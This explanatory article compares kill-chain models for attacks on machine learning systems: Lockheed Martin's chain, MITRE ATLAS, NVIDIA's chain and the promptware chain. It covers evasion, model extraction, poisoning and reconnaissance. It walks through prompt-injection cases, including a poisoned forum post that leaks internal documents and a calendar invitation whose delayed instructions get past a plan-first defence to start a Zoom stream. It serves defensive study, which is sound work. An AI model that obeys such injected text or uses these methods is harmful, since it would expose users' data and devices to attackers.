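# Kill chains for attacks on machine learning systems: reconnaissance, probing, and attacks without persistence

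## Background: intrusion kill chains and machine learning models

A kill chain models an attack as a series of stages, any of which a defender may detect or interrupt. The phrase comes from the United States military, whose targeting doctrine divides an engagement into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In 2011 three security analysts at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin applied the idea to computer intrusions. Their version spread widely among security teams, and the company still maintains it under a registered name, as Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain* shows.

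The intrusion kill chain assumes that an attacker has to get inside a victim's private network. This assumption often fits machine learning systems badly. A program that sorts images, filters mail or writes text may have a public interface, and anyone who can use it can also study it by sending inputs and reading the answers. *Attacking Machine Learning Models as Part of a Cyber Kill Chain* (Nguyen, 2017) therefore proposed a separate chain for attacks on such systems.

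### One intrusion in seven stages

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) wrote *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* for organisations that face an "advanced persistent threat", the industry's name for a well-funded, trained group that tries for years to get into the same networks. In their account, every intruder must build something that crosses a trusted boundary, establish a presence on the other side, and act from there. They divide this process into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives.

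The theft of card data from the US retailer Target in late 2013 went through all seven phases of the intrusion kill chain. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, reconstructs the breach from press reports and expert analyses, so several steps remain unconfirmed.

Reconnaissance means choosing and studying a victim. Anyone could find Target's supplier portal and facilities-management pages with a search engine, and hidden data in the files there may have let the attackers map the company's internal network. Weaponization means packing a remote-control program together with an exploit (code that uses a software flaw) into something a victim will open. In this case it was probably a PDF or an Office document. The attackers aimed it at Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania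 that had remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. Delivery was by email, at least two months before the theft began. Fazio relied on the free version of an anti-malware product, which gave no real-time protection.

In the exploitation phase, the intruder's code runs. At Fazio, that code seems to have collected passwords, and according to one press account the attackers first entered Target's own network on 12 November 2013. In the installation phase, the intruder puts a backdoor on the victim's system to be able to return. Between 15 and 28 November, the attackers placed malware on a small number of Target's cash registers, and by 30 November most of the registers had it. The malware copied card data from a register's memory before the data were encrypted. The Senate staff discuss it under both exploitation and installation, which illustrates how loosely real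 events fit the phases, particularly when an intrusion involves two companies.

Command and control is the channel between the compromised machines and an outside server. The attackers had access to Target's internal network for more than a month, but the staff could not establish how they maintained this channel. Actions on objectives, the last stage, began on 2 December. Over two weeks, the attackers moved 11 gigabytes to outside servers, at least one of them in Russia. They did this between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide the traffic in Target's busier hours. They took about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. Target learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December.

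### Breaking the chain and reading it backwards

Since the attacker has to complete every stage, a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attack. The Senate Commerce Committee staff found an opportunity to do so at each stage of the Target breach. For instance, the company could have published less about its vendors or required contractors to use a second login factor. At the installation stage, Target's detection software raised an urgent alert each time the attackers installed the malware that would send the data out, beginning on 30 November, two days before any data left. The security team did not react, and it had not allowed the software to delete the malware automatically. The staff suggest that the team may have taken the generically named alert, "malware.binary", for a false positive.

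So a link breaks only if someone acts on the alarm. The argument also requires every stage to be necessary to the attacker, a condition that was less obvious in 2011. If the attacker can skip a stage, a defence there does not stop the attack.

Hutchins and colleagues put as much weight on what analysts do after detection. If they catch an intrusion at the command-and-control stage, they know that the five earlier steps succeeded, and they can work back through them to learn how the malware arrived, which flaw let it run, and what the attacker knew about the recipients. Nguyen describes the same routine in security operations centres, where an analyst who finds installed malware traces it back to the flaw, the delivery and the payload. Analysts can also work forwards. When a filter blocks a suspicious email, they safely open the attachment to learn what it would have done, because the next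 copy may come by a route that the filter does not cover.

This work relies on indicators, which Hutchins and colleagues define as any information that objectively describes an intrusion. An indicator can be a single fact, such as a network address, a calculated value, such as a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents), or a pattern of behaviour built up from such facts. Security teams commonly use "indicator of compromise" to mean the trace of an intrusion, such as a malicious file, a changed setting, or a connection to an attacker's server.

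Three emails that reached Lockheed Martin in March 2009 show how the traces connect. In each, the attacker had hidden a backdoor inside an attachment.

| Stage | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Five recipients; harmless PDF copied from an aerospace institute's website | New recipients; another PDF from the same site | New recipients; harmless slides about celebrities |
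| Weaponization | Simple encryption with one key | Same method, same key | Same method, new key |
| Delivery | Webmail account, first network address | Same account, second network address | New account, second network address |
| Exploitation | Known but unpatched flaw in Adobe Acrobat | Same flaw, same code | Flaw in PowerPoint unknown to its maker |
| Installation | Three files | Same three files | Same three files |
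| Command and control | One outside server | Same server | Same server |
| Actions on objectives | None | None | None |

The analysts caught the email of 23 March even though no defender could have recognised its PowerPoint exploit, which used a flaw that Microsoft acknowledged only ten days later. They caught it because the attacker had reused a network address, an encryption method and the whole backdoor, despite changing the bait, the sender and the exploit.

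The installation row and the server that the backdoor contacted are the parts of the attacker's work that change least in that table, for practical reasons. Software that is to outlast the first visit must be stored in a file with a name, a location and a hash, and a defender can search every machine in the company for all three. The file stays there as long as the foothold does, whereas an email arrives once. The software also has to contact its server. The 2009 backdoor sent regular "heartbeat" messages, each of which gave defenders another chance to discover it. Installation indicators tend to last, though they are not always the most numerous. For the email of 3 March, the analysts recorded four delivery indicators and three installed files.

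Hutchins and colleagues nonetheless warn against relying on these traces. A company that looks only at what happens after exploitation has fewer indicators to work with, and an attacker can evade it by changing the backdoor and its installer. They also use "persistence" to mean both an attacker's habit of trying again and the lasting change that installation makes to the victim's system. They consider the habit a weakness because repeated attempts give the defender evidence. An attacker may well keep trying without ever needing to make a lasting change to the system.

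### The model as a target

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose behaviour comes from data. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a model as anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until they match the patterns in a collection of examples. The owner then deploys the model in a larger product, where it turns new inputs into predictions and sometimes actions. Some owners freeze the parameters at deployment, while others let the model keep learning from user inputs.

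A classifier is a model that assigns each input to a class, such as spam or legitimate mail. Many classifiers also give a confidence score, a number that expresses how strongly the model favours a class. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, shows where the score comes from. For an input x, a list of measured features, the model computes

f(x) = σ(w · x + β), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

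The weights w and the constant β are the parameters, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a mail filter uses two features: the number of suspicious words in a message, with weight 0.8, and whether the recipient knows the sender (1 for yes, 0 for no), with weight −2. β is −2, and the filter blocks any message that scores 0.5 or more. A stranger's message with four suspicious words scores σ(1.2), or about 0.77, so the filter blocks it. With three suspicious words the message scores 0.60 and is still blocked, but with two it scores 0.40 and passes.

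The message crosses the decision boundary between three words and two. This boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier's answer changes from one class to another. Here it is the line w · x + β = 0. In a large neural network it is a complex surface in a space with one dimension per input feature, but the principle is the same. The toy filter also shows why it matters how much of the answer an outsider sees. A sender who receives the score can tell that the edits are helping because it falls at every step, while one who receives only the label sees "blocked" twice and can't tell whether the edits are helping until the message gets through.

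Researchers classify attacks partly by how much the attacker knows. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish white-box, black-box and gray-box attacks. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its inner workings and may have only query access, the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they use the interfaces that the owner provides for normal use.

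The same distinctions apply to generative models, which produce text or images instead of a class. Many developers offer them as a service over the internet. Some services return only the generated text, while others also return log probabilities, which give the model's probability for each piece of the output on a logarithmic scale. Other developers publish the parameters, which gives any attacker much of what a white-box attack requires. All of these systems are also exposed to ordinary hacking. A thief who breaks into a company's servers and copies a model's parameters has carried out a conventional intrusion, which the seven stages describe well enough.

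### Evasion, extraction, inversion and poisoning

Evasion means changing an input so that a deployed model produces the output the attacker wants. Lohn demonstrated it on a photograph of Healy Hall, a turreted building at Georgetown. A common image classifier labelled the original a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After pixel changes that a person would struggle to notice, it labelled the photograph a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. Lohn ran this white-box attack on a free online processor using projected gradient descent, a published method that computes how to alter each pixel from the model's parameters. Evasion outside the laboratory tends to be cruder. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had classified with low certainty and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers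 had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation.

Model extraction uses the answers to queries to recover a model's parameters or architecture, or to build a working copy. An attacker may want the copy itself, but Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step toward other attacks, because it turns a black-box attack into something closer to a white-box one. They mention researchers who trained a substitute for the security company Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from it to evade the real filter.

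Model inversion uses a model's outputs to infer information about its training data. In the version Nguyen outlines, the attacker adjusts an image pixel by pixel to maximise the model's score for a chosen class, until a face emerges. Vassilev and colleagues categorise model inversion as data reconstruction, but they say that it produces only a typical representative of a class, an image similar in meaning to those in the training set, and cannot directly reconstruct the training data. Some descriptions of the method overstate what it can do. Such an image can still be a serious leak if the class is a single person.

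Poisoning corrupts a model during training, usually through its training examples. The attacker may aim to degrade the model in general, change its answer on a few chosen inputs, or plant a hidden trigger. Vassilev and colleagues regard such attacks as difficult in practice, since the attacker needs some control over the training process, but the real cases they list did not depend on a break-in, because the systems learned continually from what the public sent them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after Twitter users corrupted it in less than 24 hours of conversation. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour.

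An attacker can carry out evasion, extraction and inversion by opening an account or using a free service and sending queries that the owner has invited. Lohn observes that some attacks on machine learning need little or no access to the victim's system or network, and that the underlying flaws often cannot be patched as ordinary software can. In their 2011 kill chain, Hutchins and colleagues list patching as the measure for denying exploitation. The most consistent traces in their case study came from files on a disk and calls to an outside server, and an attacker who only sends queries and reads replies need not leave either. This raises the question of which of the chain's seven stages remain when the victim offers access to everyone.

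## Kill chains written for attacks on machine learning

Nguyen keeps all seven of Lockheed Martin's stages but changes what the attacker does in them. The target is a model used for defence, typically a classifier that helps a security operations centre tell hostile network traffic from ordinary traffic. Nguyen defines an attack by the model's purpose, so an attacker can damage more than its accuracy. For example, an attacker could send the classifier large numbers of barely hostile inputs. Even if it classifies them all correctly, the alerts may wear out the analysts who have to check them.

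### Seven stages made mostly of queries

During reconnaissance, the attacker finds out what kind of model protects the target and whether it is related to an open-source model, as Nguyen believes most commercial security products are. Small, scattered queries can help, as can an insider who mentions something as innocent as the number of alerts per day. During weaponization, the attacker prepares an optimised set of probes instead of a malicious file, along with an "adaptive engine", a program that adjusts the probes as the answers come in. The most useful probes lie close to the decision boundary, which moves from day to day as the owner retunes the model, so they need constant adjustment.

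In the delivery stage, the attacker sends a first wave of probes. Nguyen expects analysts to respond to the borderline cases by retuning the model, which may loosen the boundary. The exploitation stage is model extraction. The attacker sends the full set of probes, builds a surrogate model from the answers, and uses it offline to predict how the real model will respond to a planned attack.

The installation stage differs most from the original kill chain. For Hutchins and colleagues, installation meant putting a backdoor on a disk, whereas Nguyen's attacker poisons the model with coordinated probes until it lets later attacks through. The lasting change is in the model's parameters, where a search for malicious files would not find it. This works only if the owner retrains or retunes the model on the traffic it receives. The command-and-control stage again resembles a conventional intrusion.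 The attacker now has a safe path past the model, sets up a hidden channel to compromised machines behind it, and goes on to the final objective.

This order makes sense when the model controls access to a network. An attacker who only wants a copy of the model is finished at the exploitation stage.

Nguyen tried out the early steps on a public demonstration page for IBM's Watson image-recognition service. The target was a classifier trained on 50 photographs of domestic cats, which stood for normal traffic, and 50 of female lions, which stood for attacks. Nguyen, playing the attacker, sent it twelve new photographs, six of each animal, and recorded the class and confidence score that came back for each. Those photographs and answers went into a second model on the same IBM service. For a new picture a, such as a bobcat or a cheetah, the second model found the most similar of the twelve photographs,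 q, and the attacker estimated the target's score as

estimated score(a) = similarity(a, q) × score(q).

If a bobcat matched one of the cats with a similarity of 0.8, and the classifier had given that cat a score of 0.9, the estimate would be 0.72. The attacker submits the picture with the highest estimate to the real classifier. If the real score is close to the estimate, the attacker prepares more pictures of that kind. If it isn't, the attacker adds the new answer to the second model and tries another picture.

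The demonstration proves very little. Nguyen gives no figures for how closely the estimates matched the real scores, so it is unclear whether twelve queries are enough to predict anything. This matters because Nguyen wanted to make extraction practical against a protected system, after earlier researchers had needed thousands of queries. Nguyen chose the twelve photographs at random, despite recommending images that cover the range of confidence scores. Both models ran on the same underlying technology, and the second looked up similar pictures instead of learning where the boundary lay. The demonstration also included no defender. Nguyen describes how the owner might retune the classifier on borderline pictures but did not show this happening, so the installation stage has no experimental support.

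One of Nguyen's recommendations would still help with that stage. Designers should build models that log who changed what, how far the model has drifted, and how its error rates have changed, so that the owner can notice gradual mis-training and restore an earlier version.

### A matrix of goals

An attacker who alternates between a surrogate and the real model does not move through stages in order. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has a looser structure that accommodates this more easily. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, started ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) in 2020 and based it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attacks on conventional networks.

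ATLAS is a matrix whose columns are tactics, the goals an attacker may pursue. Each column lists the techniques for reaching that goal. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The tactics include reconnaissance, initial access, persistence, command and control, lateral movement (spreading from one system to others) and impact. The contents change quickly. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), MITRE announced a move to monthly releases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single project with industry. The 2026.05 release held about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry from the training company CyberDefenders.

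AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging are the two tactics without a counterpart in ATT&CK. AI Model Access covers every way of reaching the model itself, from full knowledge of its internals to influence over only the physical surroundings in which the system collects its data, for instance by putting something in front of a camera. Between these extremes, an attacker might query the model through a public interface or use a product that runs the model internally. MITRE separates this from initial access, which means a foothold in the system that houses the model. A customer with an ordinary account can therefore have model access without having broken into anything.

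In AI Attack Staging, the attacker prepares an attack on that particular model. The attacker may train a surrogate (ATLAS calls it a proxy model), craft inputs that cause the target to make errors, or poison the target. MITRE warns that some of this is hard to prevent because it happens offline. In the extreme case, described in *Full AI Model Access*, MITRE's entry on white-box access, an attacker who has taken a copy of the model can both craft and test an attack where the victim can't see it. CyberDefenders considers these two tactics a blind spot for defenders who think only about machines and networks.

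The definitions don't require an attacker to go through the tactics in order. CyberDefenders suggests that reading the columns from left to right traces an attack from reconnaissance to impact, which may be a convenient way to teach the matrix. But under MITRE's wording, an attacker can use model access at any point from staging to impact, and can use what reconnaissance turns up for further reconnaissance. Someone who queries a model, trains a surrogate, tests an input on the real model and then corrects the surrogate moves between model access and staging several times.

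This flexibility makes the matrix less useful for predicting an attacker's next move. An analyst who finds a backdoor knows from the Lockheed Martin chain that it will probably call an outside server next, but a customer who has trained a surrogate model could take many next steps, or none. Defenders can also set priorities using ATLAS's labels, which mark techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new filter that sorts the matrix by these labels. In version 2026.07, collecting an organisation's public models and data counts as realized, while reading its technical blogs for clues counts only as feasible.

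### Applications built on language models

NVIDIA returned to a sequence of attack stages in September 2025, but for a different target. *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* covers applications that use a language model to work on other people's documents, messages and tools. A language model reads its owner's instructions and any outside text as one stream, so an attacker's text can pass for an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is direct if the attacker types the text into the application, and indirect if the attacker leaves it in a web page, email or shared file that the application later reads for someone else.

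The chain has five stages:

- **Recon.** The attacker maps the routes by which outside data reach the model, the tools that the application can use, its safeguards and its memory. This is often interactive, with the attacker sending inputs and studying errors and behaviour.
- **Poison.** The attacker places a malicious input where the model will process it.
- **Hijack.** The model processes the input and produces what the attacker wants, such as a call to a tool or a reply with private data encoded in it.
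- **Persist.** The malicious text stays in the session history, the application's memory or a shared database, and keeps its influence.
- **Impact.** The model's output changes something outside the model. The application may send a message, approve a payment or leak a file.

NVIDIA uses "poison" more broadly than usual, to include prompt injection and the altered images used in evasion attacks.

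A branch labelled "iterate/pivot" makes this chain loop. It applies to agents, systems in which a model plans its own steps and carries them out with tools. An attacker who has hijacked an agent can have it contaminate further data sources, rewrite its goals, or fetch new instructions from outside at every step. The loop therefore begins only after a successful hijack. The earlier trial and error, in which the attacker varies an input and watches the response, is part of recon and has no loop of its own.

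NVIDIA illustrates the chain with an invented attack on an application that answers questions from a database of documents. In the recon stage, the attacker learns that the database contains valuable internal material and that the application also collects comments from a public developer forum. The attacker writes a forum post containing a hidden instruction, and the application copies the post into its database. When a user later asks about the same topic, the application retrieves the post together with internal documents. The model follows the instruction and encodes the documents in its reply. The user's browser sends the data to the attacker's server when it displays the reply.

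The attacker needs no further step to achieve persistence, because the instruction stays active for as long as the post remains in the database. The attack does not use the loop either, because this application follows fixed steps and does not plan. The example clearly shows that defences can be added at several points. The owner could clean forum posts before storing them, process public and internal documents in separate calls to the model, log which sources went into each answer, or strip web addresses from the replies. Any of these might have stopped or limited the theft, but NVIDIA did not test them for the article, which also promotes the company's own guardrail software.

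### Reconnaissance after entry

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) deal with the same kind of application but treat the prompt itself as the malware. They call it "promptware", a word one of them had already used in 2024. The term covers text, images or audio that make a language model misuse the permissions of the application around it. Their chain has seven stages.

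Initial access is the prompt injection, which ends when the malicious instructions are in the model's context, the material it uses to produce an answer. Privilege escalation is jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something it was trained or instructed to refuse. The attacker doesn't need to capture an administrator account, because the model is already able to do what it refuses. Reconnaissance comes third, followed by persistence, in which the instructions outlast the first interaction. Command and control lets the attacker send new instructions to the compromised application. Lateral movement spreads the attack to other users, programs or devices, and actions on objective are the theft, fraud or damage that the attacker wanted.

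Reconnaissance follows entry because the injected prompt carries it out. An attacker who hides instructions in a public web page may not know which application will read them. Once inside, the prompt can have the model list the files, tools and data stores it can reach, and choose the next step accordingly. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a shorter article for the website Lawfare, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) add that this lets the attack advance by itself without alerting the victim. The attack's success depends on how well the victim's model can reason about its surroundings.

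This difference from the older chain is real, but it is partly a matter of naming. ATLAS separates Reconnaissance, which covers information for planning future operations, from Discovery, which covers what the attacker learns after getting in. The third promptware stage corresponds to Discovery. The promptware chain has no stage for the attacker's earlier study of the target, though that study clearly still happens. Brodt and colleagues say that reconnaissance is optional because many attackers write every step into the prompt in advance for a specific application. An attacker can do that only after learning how the application works.

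Where a kill chain places reconnaissance also affects what defenders can do. NVIDIA puts it first and recommends limiting access, removing revealing details from error messages, watching for probing, and training models to resist attempts to extract sensitive information. Brodt and colleagues review defences for all seven of their stages and find none for reconnaissance. Schneier and colleagues nonetheless include "constraining reconnaissance" in their advice to defenders, but don't say how to do it.

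### Counting stages in 36 cases

Brodt and colleagues applied the chain to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 to show that it describes real attacks. In the paper's case table, 22 cases cross four or more stages, of which 13 cross four and nine cross five, the most of any case. The abstract gives this count as at least 21 and the introduction as at least 15, which are both true but low. Fifteen is the count for 2025 and January 2026 alone.

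All 36 cases have initial access and an action on objective, and 33 have privilege escalation, so almost every case has at least three stages. Persistence appears in 17 cases, lateral movement in 11, command and control in two, and reconnaissance in one. Most of the cases that have four or more stages do so because the malicious text persisted or spread.

Brodt and colleagues call the cases prominent, but they give no rule for finding or selecting them. They also don't say who decided whether a case showed a given stage, or how they settled doubtful ones. Twelve of the 36 cases come from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, and another three come from earlier work by Ben Nassi, a co-author of the paper. Those three all reach five stages, and one is the only case with reconnaissance.

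The cases are weak evidence that attacks have grown steadily more elaborate. Those with four or more stages rose from none of three in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 since then. The first period has too few cases to support a trend, and the difference between the other two is modest. Many of the cases are also demonstrations by researchers, who tend to publish what nobody has shown before. That would raise the count even if criminals had kept using the simplest methods.

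The count also depends on coding decisions. A malicious email counts as initial access when an assistant first reads it, and also as persistence because the assistant may read it again. Nine of the 17 cases of persistence are like this. If such an item counts only once, five cases fall below four stages, leaving 17 with at least four. In three cases, the entry under privilege escalation seems to describe how the application automatically fetches documents or starts tools, with no sign of a jailbreak. The stricter count already excludes all three. Somewhat under half of the cases therefore reach at least four stages on a cautious reading, compared with about three in five under the original coding.

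Even the higher figure would not show that the stages form a chain in Lockheed Martin's sense. Blocking any one stage stops an attack only if every stage is necessary, and in the promptware model only initial access and the final action are always necessary. Brodt and colleagues accept that an attacker does not need a jailbreak if the model would perform the requested action anyway. In their model, command and control depends on persistence, but the other stages can proceed without either. A perfect defence against persistence would have had no effect on 19 of the 36 attacks.

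The table sets the four models side by side.

| Model | Target | Order of stages | Place of reconnaissance | Persistence as a stage | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | A model that guards a network | Reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, action | First | Yes, as poisoning of the model | Not between stages, though the attacker keeps adjusting the probes |
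| MITRE's ATLAS | Any AI system and the infrastructure around it | 16 tactics in no required order | A separate tactic, with Discovery for what the attacker learns inside | Yes, as one tactic among 16 | Attackers can return to any tactic |
| NVIDIA | An application that uses AI models, including agents | Recon, poison, hijack, persist, impact | First | Yes, sometimes automatic | Yes, after a hijack, mainly in agents |
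| Brodt and colleagues | An application built on a language model | Initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, actions on objective | Third, and optional | Yes, but optional | Only repeated queries within reconnaissance |

### One document, five stages

A single calendar invitation can cover five of the seven promptware stages, so "chain" may not be the right word. Nassi and two co-authors demonstrated the attack on Google's assistant in 2025. They put instructions in the title of an event and shared the event with the victim. When the victim asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the title, took on the role it described, and waited. The victim then said something like "thanks", and the assistant opened a link to the video-calling program Zoom, which began streaming video of the victim.

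Brodt and colleagues divide this attack into five stages. The invitation is initial access, its persuasive wording is privilege escalation, and its presence in the calendar is persistence. Opening Zoom from within the assistant is lateral movement, and the video stream is action on objective. But the attacker only wrote one short text and sent it once, so the chain can be seen as misdescribing the attack by presenting the properties of one message as a campaign of five steps.

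Brodt and colleagues concede much of this. They write that attackers may skip, combine or merge stages, and call the chain "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". Schneier and colleagues give the practical reason for keeping the chain. They think nobody can fix prompt injection with current language models, so defenders should assume malicious text will get in and concentrate on what happens next.

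The invitation supports that reply because its effects took place at different times and in different parts of the system. The event first arrived in a calendar, where a filter could have examined it. Later the assistant fetched the title into the model's context, where the application could have kept it apart from the user's request. The assistant then called a function to open a link, and it could have asked the user for confirmation first. Finally the phone launched Zoom, which narrower permissions for the assistant would have prevented. An owner who thinks of the attack only as "a malicious invitation" is likely to focus on the filter and overlook the other three defenses.

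The delay before "thanks" was also meant to get around a defence against prompt injection. In that defence, the application fixes its plan from the user's request before it reads any outside text, so that the text cannot add new steps. Delayed instructions get around this by waiting for a later request. This single-stage defence failed against an attack its designers had not anticipated, which is a good reason to have other defences behind it.

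The objection still applies to two uses of the chain. One is measuring how serious or sophisticated an attack is. In November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over about 47,000 dollars. Brodt and colleagues count three stages in this attack, compared with five in the calendar invitation attack. The message that worked was the 482nd attempt, but the stage count doesn't reflect the failed attempts before it.

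The other is analysts' work after an attack. With the Lockheed Martin emails of 2009, analysts could compare the bait, the exploit and the backdoor separately. If one paragraph of text carries out every stage, the attacker can change them all at once by rewriting it in a few minutes. An analyst who traces the Zoom call back to the invitation finds little else to compare with the next attack.

Stages are therefore most useful to a defender when they correspond to different events in different components. They do when an attacker plants a document in an application with tools, memory and permissions, but largely do not in extraction or evasion through a public interface. Nguyen's reconnaissance, delivery and exploitation are distinct in the attacker's plan, but to the model's owner each looks like a customer sending inputs and receiving answers.

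## Reconnaissance: what an attacker must learn, and from where

Attackers can learn much of what they need to know about a model without interacting with the owner's system. Passive reconnaissance draws on material already available, such as research papers, published code and leaked files. Active reconnaissance means sending something to the target and observing the response. A defender can log active reconnaissance, but usually can't tell which readers of the company's research blog are planning an attack.

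*Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on the systems companies use to build and run models, describes the passive sources in MITRE's ATLAS. Organisations publish papers and preprints about their models, and their technical blogs tend to be more specific about how the models work in practice. Company websites describe products and departments, and a search of the app stores turns up programs that contain a model. Job advertisements that name a software framework can also help, as can model cards, in which developers describe a model's training data, uses and limits. The attacker may then look for public data or model parameters connected with the victim, which are a good starting point for a surrogate.

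Active reconnaissance includes scanning the victim's machines for open ports and known flaws, as in any intrusion. Against a model, it mainly consists of probing.

Victims sometimes leave this material publicly accessible. In 2020 the security company SpiderSilk found a misconfigured server belonging to Clearview AI, which supplies facial recognition to police and government agencies. According to Biometric Update's *Server misconfiguration leaks source code for Clearview AI biometrics apps*, the code repository had a password, but anyone could register as a new user and log in. The repository held source code, secret keys and credentials for the cloud storage where Clearview kept finished and pre-release apps. IAPP's *Misconfigured server exposes Clearview AI's internal data* reports that the founder, Hoan Ton-That, said the leak exposed no personally identifiable information, search history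 or biometric identifiers.

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, a critique of research on evasion, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) suggest that an attacker could have used the leak to download the model and test inputs on it without limit. They assume the leak included the model, whereas Biometric Update lists code, keys and apps. SpiderSilk was not an attacker, so the scenario remains a conjecture. If they are right, a correctly configured login would have prevented this testing, which query monitoring could not have detected.

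### What the attacker needs to know

To evade a model, an attacker needs at least a rough idea of what kind of model it is, which features it uses, what other filters surround it, what kind of response they will get, and how often the owner changes the model. Some of these facts are more useful to the attacker than others.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study of military systems for the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much knowing the model and its training data helps an attacker. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. It labelled 73 percent of unaltered images correctly. They then attacked it assuming five different levels of attacker knowledge. For the levels without access to the model, they trained a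 surrogate, worked out the pixel changes on that, and tried the altered images on the real classifier.

| What the attacker has | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself, with all its parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture | 10% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Knowing nothing about the model reduced the attack's effectiveness by only ten percentage points. Attacks of this kind transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model often fools another that performs the same task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may exaggerate the effect, because its images are so uniform that the attacker's surrogate model was probably very similar to the target. When they blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different camera, the attack's effectiveness fell by only two more points.

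Not knowing how the system prepares its inputs hindered attackers much more. In another test, the defenders shuffled the pixels of every image before passing it to the classifier, in a way that would be hard for an attacker to copy. This made the attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model, but it also cut the classifier's accuracy by 20 percent. Some products may make it easy to learn how inputs are prepared. When Kaspersky tested attacks on its malware detector, its researchers assumed that a customer's computer extracts the features of a suspicious file and uploads only those. The attacker would then also have the feature-extraction program on their computer.

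Other filters can make knowledge of the model irrelevant. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study of spam detection at Facebook, where the system examines the content of a post only after a long series of defences against automation, improper access and other malicious activity. An attacker with a perfect copy of the content model might never get a post past those earlier defences.

Knowledge of a model also goes out of date. When Zhang and colleagues simulated metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, a detector's mean average precision (a score from 0 to 100 for finding and correctly naming objects) fell from 57 to 32. Retraining the detector on such images raised its score to 56. They estimate that a software update takes days or weeks to develop and hours to deploy, but the time it takes to notice the attack depends heavily on luck.

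Replacing a model whose parameters have been stolen is harder. RAND's researchers considered splitting the training data to create spare models, but each of three such models was only 10 to 12 percent accurate under attack, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the data and subjected to the same attack.

### What comes back from a query

The feedback channel limits how much the attacker can learn from each query. A filter that returns only "blocked" or "passed" provides at most one bit per query. If it returns a score between 0 and 1 to three decimal places, each query has 1,001 possible results and can provide up to log₂(1001), or almost ten bits. The table ranks the common channels by how much they reveal about the decision boundary.

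| Feedback channel | What one query can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full scores | How strongly the model favours an answer, and whether the last change helped | Proofpoint's email filter, whose scores appeared in the headers of scanned messages |
| Labels only | Which side of the boundary the input is on | The malware detector in Kaspersky's test |
| Generated text | Whether the model complied, and sometimes what documents, tools or instructions it works with | An assistant that answers questions |
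| Indirect effects | That a defender has probably reacted, often after a delay | Malware that stops contacting its server |
| Nothing | Nothing, so the attacker depends on passive sources | A camouflaged vehicle photographed by an enemy drone |

Researchers at Silent Break Security trained the surrogate mentioned earlier on Proofpoint's scores, which they collected simply by sending many emails and reading the headers. Labels alone can be enough for a determined criminal, however. Eykholt and colleagues describe two fraudsters in China who in 2018 turned photographs of real people into moving faces. They fed these to a facial recognition app through a modified phone that bypassed the camera. The app seems to have allowed unlimited attempts, so they could keep trying until it accepted a face. They used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices through a shell company.

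Generated text is difficult to rank as a feedback channel. A refusal reveals little about how close the request came to succeeding, so in this respect text is less useful to an attacker than a label from a simple classifier. But text can reveal far more than a score about the application around the model. *GraphSteal* (Gu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that look up their answers in a knowledge graph, a store of entities and the relations between them. It shows that an outsider can reconstruct the structure of the hidden graph by using the assistant's ordinary answers to choose each new question.

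Indirect effects are slow and ambiguous. If malware inside a company goes silent, a detector may have caught it, or someone may have switched off the computer. Each test also exposes a piece of the attacker's malware to the defenders. Eykholt and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much longer an attack takes under these conditions.

### The stage that research leaves out

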